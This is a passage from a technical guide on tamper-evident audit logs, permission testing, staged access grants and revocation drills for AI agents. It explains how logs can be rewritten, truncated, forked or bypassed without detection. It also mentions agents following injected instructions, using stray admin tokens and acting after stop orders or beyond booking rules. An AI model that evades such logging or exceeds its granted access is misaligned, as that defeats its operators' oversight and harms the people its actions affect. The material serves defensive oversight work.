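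Separate fields also speed up an investigation. In one incident that Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated, a text search for safety checks returned 79 entries, of which only one was relevant. A search of the right field returned only that entry.

The record should separate what happened from the agent's stated reasons. A payment service can confirm that it sent $80, but nobody can confirm why the model made the request. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the reasoning out. Its form varies between models, it may contain private data, and a provider's contract may prohibit logging it. A company that wants the reasoning for debugging can store it in a separate field, labeled as text the agent generated.

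The label is important because readers do not reliably distinguish an agent's own words from other evidence. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three language models answer questions about agents' records and quote their evidence. The models classified much of this evidence as resting on something other than the agent's own words, 18 to 55 percentage points more than a mechanical check supported.

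### Linking entries in a hash chain

A hash chain ties each entry to all the entries before it. If mᵢ is the text of entry i and H is a hash function, the logger stores

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || mᵢ),

where || means joining two pieces of data and h₀ is a fixed starting value. The text needs one fixed format, as it does in an approval digest. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the method to Haber and Stornetta, who linked hashes to prove when a document existed.

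In the log below, someone changes an $800 refund to $80. The four-character hashes are invented for the example. (A real SHA-256 hash has 64 characters.)

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Text after the edit | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund $40, order 4402 | 7c1e | Refund $40, order 4402 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Refund $800, order 4417 | b95a | Refund $80, order 4417 | 3f08 |
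| 3 | Refund $25, order 4420 | 41d7 | Refund $25, order 4420 | e6b2 |
| 4 | Refund $60, order 4431 | 90ac | Refund $60, order 4431 | 15f4 |

If the tamperer changes only the text of entry 2, a verifier calculates the hash 3f08, finds b95a in the log and raises an alarm. If the tamperer also replaces b95a with 3f08, the verifier raises the alarm at entry 3, whose stored hash depends on b95a.

But a tamperer who controls the log can replace all three hashes, from entry 2 to the end. The new chain is consistent, and a verifier who has only this log can't tell that the chain used to end in 90ac. Even at the 48 microseconds per entry that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured for their recorder, rewriting a million entries would take less than a minute.

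Removing the last entries is even easier. If the tamperer deletes entry 4, the first three still form a valid chain, and nothing in them shows that a fourth existed.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The hash chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed both changes to the last entry because each entry stores only the hash of the one before it, and no entry follows the last. These figures apply to tampering that leaves the later hashes unchanged, as the test program evidently did. Someone who recalculated those hashes would have avoided detection every time.

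### Keys that the logger erases

Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey's 1999 paper *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* protects entries written before a break-in. In outline, the logger and a trusted computer elsewhere start with the same secret key, k₁. The logger uses it to add a tag to entry 1, a short code that nobody can produce without the key. It then calculates the next key,

k₂ = H(k₁),

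erases k₁, and uses k₂ for entry 2. An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds only k₅₀₁. Nobody can feasibly run a good hash function backwards, so the intruder can't recover k₂ and forge a new tag for entry 2. The trusted computer still has k₁ and can recalculate every key to check the log.

However, the intruder can write anything from entry 501 onwards. They can also cut off the log after entry 450 and stop the logger, and the remaining entries will still pass verification. The method does not protect against a company that holds k₁ and rewrites its own log. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) adds that the keys need careful management and that a verifier has to check the entries in sequence.

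### Checkpoints outside the agent's control

A checkpoint is a signed statement of the log's length, its latest hash and the time. The logger sends it to someone who does not control the log, such as Acme's auditor. In the refund example, a checkpoint for four entries ending in 90ac would expose both attacks that the chain did not reveal, because the shortened log has three entries and the rewritten one ends in 15f4.

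The signature stops Acme from later denying that its logger issued the checkpoint, but an insider with the signing key can still sign a new checkpoint for the rewritten log. The change can be detected only if someone else has the old checkpoint to compare with the new one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorizes agents' actions from a separate machine, has the same limit. Someone with enough access to rewrite its entire audit table can escape detection unless an outside party has a copy of the latest hash.

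Entries written since the last checkpoint remain unprotected. If an agent produces one entry a second and the logger sends a checkpoint every 100 entries, a tamperer can alter or remove up to 100 seconds of history.

### Merkle trees and short proofs

To check one disputed refund against a checkpoint, an auditor with a plain chain may have to process every later entry, which could be a million. A Merkle tree makes this much cheaper. The logger hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. For four entries:

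- a, b, c and d are the hashes of entries 1 to 4
- p = H(a || b) and q = H(c || d)
- root = H(p || q)

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For entry 2 in a log of four entries, the log supplies a, the hash of entry 1, and q, which combines the hashes of entries 3 and 4. The auditor hashes entry 2 to get b, calculates p from a and b, and calculates the root from p and q. The auditor then compares this root with the one in the checkpoint, without ever seeing the other three entries.

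Each extra level in a Merkle tree doubles the number of log entries it can hold but adds only one hash to the proof that an entry is in the log. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown since an earlier checkpoint. For example, if the earlier checkpoint covered two entries and had root p, the log supplies q, the hash covering the newer entries, and the auditor checks that H(p || q) equals the new root. If someone had changed entry 1 in the meantime, the new root would no longer be computed from p, and the check would fail. In a larger log, this proof is about as small as an inclusion proof.

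Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach's 2009 paper *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* developed such trees for audit logs. *Right to History* (2026) reports that a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof. Certificate Transparency, which Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper specified for the IETF in 2013, applies both kinds of proof to public logs of website certificates. Site owners can use those logs to discover certificates that someone else obtained in their site's name.

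With Merkle trees, Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder exposed every edit and deletion, even of the last entry. This result assumes that the tamperer can't replace the stored root, so the root has to be stored off the recorder's machine.

### Witnesses and conflicting versions

A dishonest operator can fork a log by keeping two versions that start with the same entries and then differ. For example, Acme could show its auditor a log with an $800 refund and its bank one with an $80 refund. Each version has valid signatures and proofs, so neither the auditor nor the bank can detect the conflict alone.

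If the auditor and the bank compare checkpoints for the same log length, they find two different roots. Acme signed both checkpoints, so together the checkpoints prove the deception. If the lengths differ, the auditor and the bank can ask Acme for a consistency proof between the two checkpoints, which Acme can't produce.

Independent witnesses make this comparison routine. A witness stores the latest checkpoint it has seen. When the log sends a new one, the witness requires a consistency proof between the two and signs the new checkpoint only if the proof is valid. Auditors reject any checkpoint without enough witness signatures.

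Suppose there are three witnesses and an auditor requires two signatures. Two conflicting versions would need four signatures between them, so at least one witness must have signed both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. In general, if k of n witnesses must sign, a successful fork needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses, so k should be more than half of n.

Commercial gateways for agents have begun to include independent witnesses. In September 2026, Traefik Labs announced a product whose witnesses run under separate administration, according to Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026). The company says a witness can expose a rewritten history even when the operator controls both the log and its signing key. The claim follows from the design, but Traefik published it without measurements.

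Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many independent computers, so every reader can look up the same root. In their trials, the recorder exposed all ten forks with the blockchain and none without it. They consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on a neutral party. A company with an auditor that everyone accepts can send its checkpoints there instead.

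### Actions that nobody recorded

All these methods protect an entry after the logger has written it. If the agent makes a refund and the logger writes nothing, the chain, the proofs and the witnesses' signatures are all still valid.

Dai and colleagues showed with the coding agent aider that a hash chain can miss tampering by the software that writes the record. They added a hash chain to aider's record, then made the harness leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed its checks in all 28 runs. They also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

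Records can be incomplete without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this or a similar problem, 19 of its 28 records with GPT-5.5 lacked tool calls that the model had made. The rejected calls never ran, but an investigator could not tell from the records that the model had attempted them.

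Careful reading often misses tampering. When Dai and colleagues changed one item in a record, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

Zhao gives a short proof that no method of reading a log can establish that it is complete. Suppose one agent sends two approved emails and records both. Another sends the same two and an unapproved third, which it does not record. The two logs are identical, so any check that reads only the log must give the same result for both agents. Calling both logs complete, or both incomplete, would be wrong for one of the agents, so the check can only return "undetermined".

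### Who should write the record

The broker or the target service should write the record, because an action has to pass through them to take effect and no text can make them omit it from the record. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) calls for services to record each request "as observed at the boundary, not as reported by the Agent".

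A broker such as CapSeal's can record every request it handles, including those it refuses, along with the person the agent acted for. It can't record requests that bypass it. The payment service can record every refund, whatever route the request took, but may have no record of which agent or person requested it. Acme therefore needs both logs, and needs to check each against the other.

| Broker's log | Payment service's log | Possible explanation |
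|---|---|---|
| $80, order 4417 | $80, order 4417 | The logs agree |
| No entry | $60, order 4425 | A request bypassed the broker, the broker lost an entry, or someone else used the account |
| $35, order 4431 | No entry | The request failed on the way, or the service lost an entry |
| $80, order 4440 | $800, order 4440 | Something changed the request after it left the broker, or one log is wrong |

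To match entries reliably, the broker has to give each request a number that the service also stores. The comparison should allow for clocks that differ and for requests still in progress.

In an example Zhao invented, an agent's signed log contains three emails and passes its checks, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, its log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Comparing the two records can't show which happened unless the gateway also records which program sent each email. Giving the agent its own account avoids this ambiguity.

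Dai and colleagues compared the harness's record of real runs with a second log, which their sandbox kept outside the harness. The second log covered the messages between the harness and the model and the programs that ran. On one set of runs, with all the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no alarm on 84 clean records. If those 84 records were independent, the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate would be about 3.5%. The true bound is higher because the runs repeated the same 14 tasks.

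Two logs are independent only if no single person or program can change both. A copy of the broker's log in another folder lacks anything missing from the original, so it doesn't count as a second record. Even independent logs don't record actions at services that neither covers, such as a post to a public website from inside the agent's sandbox, so network rules have to block access to those services.

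Kühlewind and Birkholz say their architecture does not handle a service that refuses to record what it did, or operators who all collude. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the broker's software in a trusted execution environment so that outsiders could check which code handled the requests, but they have not built this.

An audit's conclusion also has to account for missing records. One unapproved email disproves the statement "a person approves every external email", but proving it requires a record that would show any exception. If Acme has lost an hour of its approval log, it can't tell whether the emails from that hour were approved. Zhao recommends writing down the policy, the period, which records are required, and who or what writes them before anyone looks at the evidence, and reporting "undecidable" if any of those records is missing.

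### Testing the record

Suppose Acme's logger sends a checkpoint to three witnesses every minute, and the auditor requires two of their signatures. The auditor also recalculates the whole log from its entries once a day. A team that does not run the agent compares the broker's log with the service's every 15 minutes. These intervals are examples, and a company should set its own according to how much harm the agent could do before anyone noticed.

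The tester gets full control of the log and its signing key, but not of the witnesses or the payment service. Each tampering test changes entries that a checkpoint already covers.

| Test | What the tester does | Who must detect it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the text | Changes an old refund from $800 to $80 and leaves the hashes alone | The auditor | Within a day |
| Edit and rewrite | Makes the same change and recalculates every later hash | A witness | At the next checkpoint |
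| Delete | Removes an entry from the middle, then renumbers and rehashes the rest | A witness | At the next checkpoint |
| Reorder | Swaps an approval with the refund that came before it, then rehashes | A witness | At the next checkpoint |
| Truncate | Removes the last 200 entries | A witness | At the next checkpoint |
| Fork | Shows one version to two witnesses and another to the third | The auditor, because one version has too few signatures | When the auditor receives that version |
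| Stop the logger | Ends its process, and separately fills its disk | The broker, which must refuse requests, and a witness | Immediately, and when the next checkpoint is late |
| Bypass | Sends a refund straight to the payment service with a test credential | The team that compares the logs | Within 15 minutes |

The audit record passes if every tampering alarm arrives on time, reaches someone outside the team that runs the agent, and points to the affected entries. An unaltered record must not trigger any alarms.

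The two edit tests need different detectors. A witness normally receives only hashes, so it can't detect a change to an entry's text if the logger still uses the old hash. To find the change, someone has to recalculate the hashes from the entries. If nobody does this on a schedule, the change may stay hidden until a dispute.

The tester should also remove entries written since the last checkpoint. No witness can detect this, so Acme has to catch it by comparing the audit log with the payment service's log. If Acme has no second log, it has to accept that these removals can go undetected or send checkpoints more often to limit them.

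To pass the test with the stopped logger, the broker has to write an entry before it forwards a request and add the result afterwards. If it can't write the first entry, it refuses the request. If it crashes between the two writes, the log contains a request without a result, and somebody has to check the service to find out what happened. A full disk therefore stops the agent's work, but for an agent that moves money, this is better than letting it act without a record.

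Losing contact with the witnesses is less urgent, because the broker is still recording. Bindschaedler and colleagues let actions continue when the blockchain is unavailable, which lengthens the unprotected period. They also warn that an operator could delay checkpoints on purpose. A company can set the broker to stop after a fixed time without a countersigned checkpoint, such as five minutes.

### What it costs

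Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the cost of each layer on an ordinary computer, using mostly simulated work.

| Recorder | Median time per entry | Size per entry |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text log | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes |
| Structured fields in a binary format | 6.0 µs | 476 bytes |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes |
| With Merkle trees of 100 entries | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes |
| With signed roots for a blockchain | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes |

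The full system takes about 48 microseconds in total, about 27 more than a plain log. The paper's abstract incorrectly describes all 48 as added time. Some of the slowest 1% of entries took about 30 milliseconds or more because the recorder prepares and signs a root after every hundredth entry, though it could do this in the background. On 38 actions from a real coding agent, the full recorder added about 14 microseconds to each.

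Publishing a root for every 100 entries would cost a projected $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-fee blockchain, but $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. These figures depend on assumed fees and an assumed price for the currency.

*AuditWeave* (2026), a logging library for AI-assisted work, recorded about 44,600 chained events a second on one processor core, or roughly 22 microseconds each. This took 93 times as long as adding the same events to a list in memory, but that ratio exaggerates the burden because adding to a list takes almost no work. A model usually needs far longer to choose its next action, so recording time is not a good reason to leave out tamper evidence. Running witnesses, comparing logs and investigating mismatches will probably cost a company much more, and these measurements don't include that work.

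### The IETF's session on agent auditing

These tests assume that Acme controls the broker and can read the payment service's log. When an agent passes work to another company's agent, the two companies may use different formats and have no shared request number. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The request went through the user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent, and the user cannot tell which one was at fault.

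The draft proposes four types of record: what the user and the agent said to each other, what actions took effect, who delegated authority to whom, and how permissions changed. All four carry a shared identifier, so an investigator can connect them across companies and trace the final payment back through the delegation chain to the person's request.

In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May to hold a meeting about forming a working group on the subject. The IETF declined in July but gave the topic a session at its November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda barred presentations of draft solutions and set aside 15 minutes for use cases, including cloud provisioning by companies, and 30 minutes for an open discussion of what a working group should cover. Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture was an individual proposal without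 formal standing when they revised it in September, and its field names are placeholders, so a company that already needs records has to agree on a format with its partners.

### Privacy and secrets in logs

The shared identifier also creates the tracking risk that Flanagan sees in delegation records. She imagines an agent looking for a flight for a user who has a medical condition and is travelling to a job interview they want to keep from their current employer. The airline needs the booking, but a linked record could also reveal the condition and the interview. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service a different identifier, or encrypting the shared one so that only the auditor can read it.

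Tamper evidence makes sensitive data harder to remove, because deleting an entry breaks the chain. To avoid this, the logger encrypts the request and result, stores them outside the chain, and puts only their hash in the entry. Acme can later destroy the content, and the chain will still pass its checks. *aiAuthZ* takes this approach. It clears old content after a set period, keeps the decisions and hashes, and records the clearing as a new entry.

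A hash does not always hide the content it was computed from. A ten-digit phone number has only 10 billion possible values, so a modern graphics card can hash them all in seconds and find the match. The logger should therefore add a long random value to the content before hashing it, store that value with the encrypted content, and destroy both together.

Separate encryption keys also limit what an auditor sees. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate each entry's key from a key for its batch, so Acme could open three disputed entries out of a thousand and keep the others closed. But anyone who obtains the batch key, perhaps by court order, can open the whole batch. Destroying one entry's key also does not erase its content, since anyone with the batch key can calculate the entry's key again.

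Passwords and tokens should never enter the record, even in encrypted form. The safest logger copies only the fields on a fixed list. A logger that saves every tool call in full, as OpenClaw's does, will eventually save a key. A tester can check for leaks by putting a canary secret in a request, a login header and an error message, then searching for it in the log, the separate content store and their backups. If a real key gets into the log, the company has to replace the key, because someone may have read it before the log was cleaned.

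Once content is destroyed, it can't be recovered from the remaining hash, which can only confirm that a copy matches the original. If Acme erases the details of a refund after 30 days and the customer disputes it after 60, the log proves only that an entry existed. Acme should keep those details until the dispute period ends.

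## Deciding what to grant, for how long, and how to withdraw it

After running the tests, Acme has to decide which operations the agent may perform, on which systems and until when. A Cloud Security Alliance survey of 383 IT and security professionals, cited by the IT auditors' association ISACA, found that fewer than 25% of organizations had formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities. Oasis Security, which sells tools for managing such identities, commissioned the survey.

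### Which failures block a grant

A company can often compensate for a weak test result by giving the agent less access. If the agent sometimes confuses two similar names, Acme can restrict it to changes that somebody can undo. This works only while the restriction holds, and the agent could bypass it with an administrator token left within its reach. For each failure, Acme should check whether narrower access would contain the damage.

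| Failed test | Would a narrower grant help? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can use a production credential outside its grant | No, because the other credential has its own scope | No grant |
| The service or broker accepts a forbidden request | No, because nothing enforces the limit | No grant |
| Another process can pass as the agent | Only if Acme would give every program on that machine the same access | No grant |
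| Nobody can withdraw access within the set time | No, because the harm can continue | No grant |
| A request can bypass the audit record | No, because Acme couldn't tell whether its limits were holding | No grant |
| An action can change after approval | Yes | Exclude every action that needs approval |
| The agent follows some injected instructions | Yes, if it loses either the outside text or the power to do harm | Keep strangers' text away from it, or allow no changes and no outgoing messages |
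| The agent sometimes picks the wrong resource | Yes | Allow only reversible changes |
| The agent takes a few more steps after a stop order | Yes | Allow only small batches |

A high average refusal rate can hide a failure that should block the grant. Suppose Acme's installation refuses 58 of 60 forbidden requests, or 96.7%. If the two it accepts are requests to delete a production volume and create a new token, an attacker who tries all 60 will succeed every time. An agent looking for a way around an obstacle may also find these two requests.

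Averages work better for mistakes that happen at random, but even then Acme should report the rate for each kind of task separately. Five harmful results in 1,000 trials is a rate of 0.5%, but if all five came from the 20 trials with a hostile invoice, the rate for those trials is 25%.

If the installation passes every boundary test, the behaviour results help determine the scope. After 300 clean trials, the agent's true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At 200 releases a month, that would mean up to two bad releases. If an engineer can reverse each one for $500, the expected loss is at most $1,000 a month. If each failure instead destroyed data worth $200,000, the expected loss could reach $400,000 a month. Acme could reasonably accept the first risk and refuse the second.

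### Testing what a credential really permits

A credential can permit more than its label suggests. Crane created the PocketOS token to manage web domains, but it could also delete storage. Permissions can also grow later, for example when an administrator gives a new role to a group that includes the agent. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK list overly broad entitlements and unintended role inheritance among the causes of excessive access.

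A credential's effective permissions are the operations the service actually accepts from its holder. A tester finds them by trying both allowed and forbidden operations in a safe copy of the service.

1. List every operation in the service's API, including any that its web dashboard does not offer, and mark those the agent needs. If there are 120 operations and three environments, there are 360 combinations. An agent that needs 11 of them should get 349 refusals.

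2. Give the copy the same roles, groups and policies as production, and issue the credential by the normal procedure. AWS advises testers to write down which systems are in scope and which are excluded. It also advises them to replace test credentials after each round, because logs and reports may have captured them.

3. Send each request with an administrator's credential first, to confirm that the request is valid, then restore the copy.

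4. Send each request with the agent's credential, and judge the result by the state of the system, not by the reply.

5. Look for ways to gain permissions. The tester should try to create another token, edit the agent's role and alter a script that a more powerful account runs. If a deployment agent can edit the release script, it may be able to do anything the release system can do, even if the service refuses all its direct requests.

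6. Remove a permission while the agent is working. The next request that needs it should fail. The six agencies warn that a service that checks permissions only at start-up leaves a stale "allow" decision for an attacker to exploit.

The credential passes if every needed operation works, the service blocks all the others, and the tester finds no way to gain more access. The result covers only the operations on the list, and production may come to differ from the copy, so Acme should regularly compare their permission settings.

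Choosing the 11 operations is harder than testing them. In its concept paper, NIST asked how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict the actions it will need. Acme can start with the operations the agent used in successful trials, then review the list once the agent is in use.

For that review, ISACA distinguishes authorized scope (what an agent may do) from exercised scope (what it does). In its example, an agent with permission to draft replies to support tickets also reads customers' purchase histories, checks their billing and searches the complaint logs. Its credential allows all of this, although nobody agreed to it. Acme could remove permissions that the agent has not used for 30 days and investigate any use that does not fit its task.

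### Expiry, caps, backups and undo periods

An agent's access token should expire within minutes, so that a leaked copy soon stops working, and the grant itself within weeks, so that the agent loses access unless a person renews it. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, warns in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) about refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens. He calls a refresh token "a long-lived secret by another name" if it is stored beside a short-lived token.

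Spending and rate limits should cover the agent and its sub-agents together. Otherwise, an agent that starts five sub-agents gets six times the limit. A rate limit gives people time to notice a series of bad requests, but it doesn't reduce the damage from a single bad request.

Backups belong in a separate account that no credential within the agent's reach can change. The tester should try to delete a backup with the agent's credential, then restore one to an empty system and time the restore. PocketOS had a backup it could restore, but it was three months old.

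An undo period has to be longer than the time people take to notice a mistake. With a 48-hour period, a deletion at 18:00 on Friday becomes permanent at 18:00 on Sunday. A company with nobody at work on weekends needs at least 72 hours. The agent's credential must not allow it to shorten the period or empty the trash early.

Some changes that look reversible cannot be undone. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a press report about an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put them back. Acme should call an operation reversible only after a person has reversed it in the copy without the agent's help. Even then, restoring a database does not recall an email that has been sent or give a customer back a missed class.

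### A deployment agent in four stages

Suppose Acme wants an agent to release new versions of its software and delete storage volumes it no longer needs. The six agencies recommend starting with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* summarizes their advice as increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. The plan below applies this advice to Acme, using illustrative names, dates and thresholds.

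| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed first | Approver | Expires | When it goes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No live access | Release software in an isolated copy with fake credentials | Proof that the copy cannot reach production | Tom Bickley, release team lead | 27 January 2027 | Testing stops if the agent reaches a real system |
| Read-only | Read production status and logs; propose releases for an engineer to run | A pass on every boundary test; 300 independent trials with no harm or unauthorized attempt | Marian Hale, head of operations | 24 February 2027 | To no live access after an attempted write, a leaked canary or use of another credential |
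| Reversible changes | Release reviewed versions to 5% of servers, up to 15 times a day, and roll them back | 200 proposals, with at least 190 run unchanged and none harmful; 20 successful rollbacks by an engineer; a revocation drill in production | Marian Hale | 31 March 2027 | To read-only after a failed rollback or two bad releases in a week; to no live access after an unauthorized attempt |
| Limited irreversible changes | Also delete retired volumes, up to two a day, each with a bound approval | 300 live releases with no unauthorized attempt; 300 correct trial deletions in the copy; a full restore from backup in the past 30 days; approvers' refusal of at least 45 of 60 fake harmful requests | Joan Petrie, chief technology officer | 28 April 2027 | To reversible changes after an approved deletion of the wrong volume; to no live access after any unapproved deletion |

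Access ends on the expiry date unless the approver renews it based on new evidence. Any engineer on call may immediately move the agent back to an earlier stage, but only the named approver may move it forward. From the read-only stage on, the approver comes from outside the team that built the agent. While the agent works in production, Acme keeps testing it in the copied environment with hostile emails and stray tokens.

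Thakker similarly distinguishes reading from changing. He would let an infrastructure agent propose a change and run the plan, but would send the change itself through the same review and pipeline as a human's. He also wants each request to carry the identities of the agent and the engineer who asked, so that the agent can do only what both are allowed to do.

Deletions show why the last stage needs several protections. After 300 correct trial deletions, the error rate could still be 1%. At that rate, an agent making two deletions a day for 20 working days would have a 33% chance of making at least one wrong deletion (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). If approvers catch three quarters of the errors, the chance falls to about 10%, and the separate backup has to cover the errors they miss. If Acme finds a 10% chance of having to restore a volume too high, it should stop at reversible changes.

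The six agencies might tell Acme to stop there anyway. They advise organizations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and deleting production storage is not low-risk. But according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, they also want human approval for high-impact actions, and that approval would be unnecessary if agents never took such actions. An organization that follows the stricter advice would not use the last stage.

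### Changes that require retesting

Each grant should name the versions that Acme tested. Five kinds of change end it:

- A new model, including one that the provider substitutes under the same name. Acme repeats the canary and behaviour trials.
- A new prompt, meaning the agent's standing instructions. Acme repeats the same trials.
- New or updated tools. Acme repeats the canary and prompt injection trials and checks what each tool can reach. ISACA recommends a register that gives every approved tool an owner, a business reason, a version and a review date.
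- New permissions. Acme repeats the effective-permission test and the revocation drill, and adds behaviour trials for anything the agent could not do before.
- A new harness. Acme repeats everything, because the harness handles secrets, identity, approvals and stop orders.

The old version can keep working under its grant while the new one starts with no live access. If the harness needs an urgent security fix, Acme can rerun the boundary tests and limit the agent to read-only access until the behaviour trials finish.

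Acme should not rely on people to notice changes to an agent. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, proposes tying an agent's short-lived identity to verifiable facts, such as a signature of its current code and model. Services would check these facts at every critical operation, much as Zhou's verifier checks the tool list.

### The revocation drill

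A NIST workshop in May, with more than 400 participants, identified credential revocation as needing more attention. Isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can reach several connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

Tokens can also keep working after their owner cancels them. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it, so they accept a cancelled token until it expires. A gateway may cache an earlier decision to allow the agent, and each sub-agent may have its own token. Acme therefore has to measure how long withdrawal takes.

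1. Give the agent a long task in the copy, with two sub-agents and a scheduled job. Each sends a numbered, harmless change every second to every service it can use. A test program holds copies of all the tokens and keeps sending after the agent stops, because an agent that stops voluntarily can make a failed revocation look successful.

2. In the middle of the task, tell the engineer on call to withdraw access using the written procedure. The clock starts with this order.

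3. Find the last accepted request for every token in each service's own log.

4. Try to regain access with a refresh token, an open connection, a restart and a request for a new workload identity. If the identity entry still exists, the agent may get a new token within seconds.

5. Check that other agents still work. If several share a credential, the engineer may hesitate to withdraw it.

6. Have a person finish or reverse the interrupted work without the agent. A release that stops halfway leaves servers running different versions.

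Acme repeats the drill in production, using harmless requests, before letting the agent change anything there. These invented results come from a drill with a 60-second limit.

| Route | Last effect after the order |
|---|---|
| Requests through the broker | 3 seconds |
| A gateway that remembers decisions for five minutes | 4 minutes 50 seconds |
| The agent's own 15-minute token | 11 minutes 40 seconds |
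| A sub-agent's 15-minute token | 14 minutes 10 seconds |
| A release that the agent had already scheduled | 22 minutes |

The result is 22 minutes, and the installation fails. The average is about ten and a half minutes, but none of the routes took close to that. The broker did well because the agent never held a token for the service, so the engineer only had to switch off the agent's access to the broker.

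The exposure from a token is the request rate multiplied by the time the token keeps working. At 40 requests a minute, a new 15-minute token allows

40 × 15 = 600 requests

after the order to withdraw it. If the order comes at a random point in the token's life, the average is 300. An agent and two sub-agents, each with a new token and the same request rate, could make 1,800. If Acme also takes ten minutes to notice the problem, the agent alone makes up to 1,000 requests from the time the problem starts. And if the authorization server still exchanges the cancelled token for a new one, a sub-agent could do this in the last second and continue for another 15 minutes, which brings that route to 1,200 requests after the order.

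If each request returns 100 customer records, 600 requests can copy 60,000. A one-minute token would cut this to 4,000 records, but the agent would have to renew it every minute. Alternatively, the service can check each request with the authorization server. Withdrawal then takes effect almost immediately, but an outage at that server stops all the work.

Short-lived tokens offer little protection against a single deletion, so deletions need a period in which they can be undone. Revocation also doesn't retrieve data that the agent has already copied. In a comment on NIST's August post, a representative of the vendor Atsign argued that revocation should apply to data already delivered and said that the company's product does this. That can work only if the recipient has to open the data through software that checks with the owner, so it doesn't cover ordinary copies.

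Participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggested mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents. Acme can set its broker to withdraw access automatically when somebody uses a canary secret or the agent exceeds a rate limit. The drill should test both automatic and manual withdrawal.

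### What official and professional bodies ask for

#### NIST's tenets

NIST published ten tenets for agent identity on 27 October 2026. Booth and colleagues (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, present them as the second post in the series that began in August. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets together call for:

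- an identity for each agent, separate from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it
- minimal, temporary and revocable access, with human involvement when the stakes rise
- a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try
- a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter

These aims match most of Acme's tests, but the tenets are design principles without pass marks. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. The project's February concept paper drew more than 600 responses, and NIST now plans demonstrations for businesses and consumers. The final product will be a practice guide with example systems built from commercial technology.

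#### ISACA and AWS

ISACA poses four questions about the minimum evidence a company needs before it approves a production agent. Can the company trace the full chain of delegation? Does it know which tools the agent can call? Does it monitor the scope the agent actually uses? Does it have a baseline for all production agents that includes an owner, permitted and prohibited actions, and a plan for retiring them?

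Most of this evidence is documents and logs, though ISACA suggests one practical test, tracing a completed task back to the original human request. A company could answer all four questions well and still have a token that works for 15 minutes after it is revoked.

AWS's guidance explains how to run security tests safely. For systems with several agents, it recommends testing each connection between agents before testing the whole chain. It lets the customer decide what counts as passing.

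#### The "rogue agents" document

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticized a NIST document in TechRadar on 3 December. That document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which NIST published on 16 October with two other US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It is separate from the ten tenets. ("Super intelligence" is the term that federal agencies must now use for AI.)

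The document contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says companies deploying agents can use them too. It also calls the document the first government effort to tell designers and deployers how to reduce the risks of agentic AI, although the six agencies had published their own document in May.

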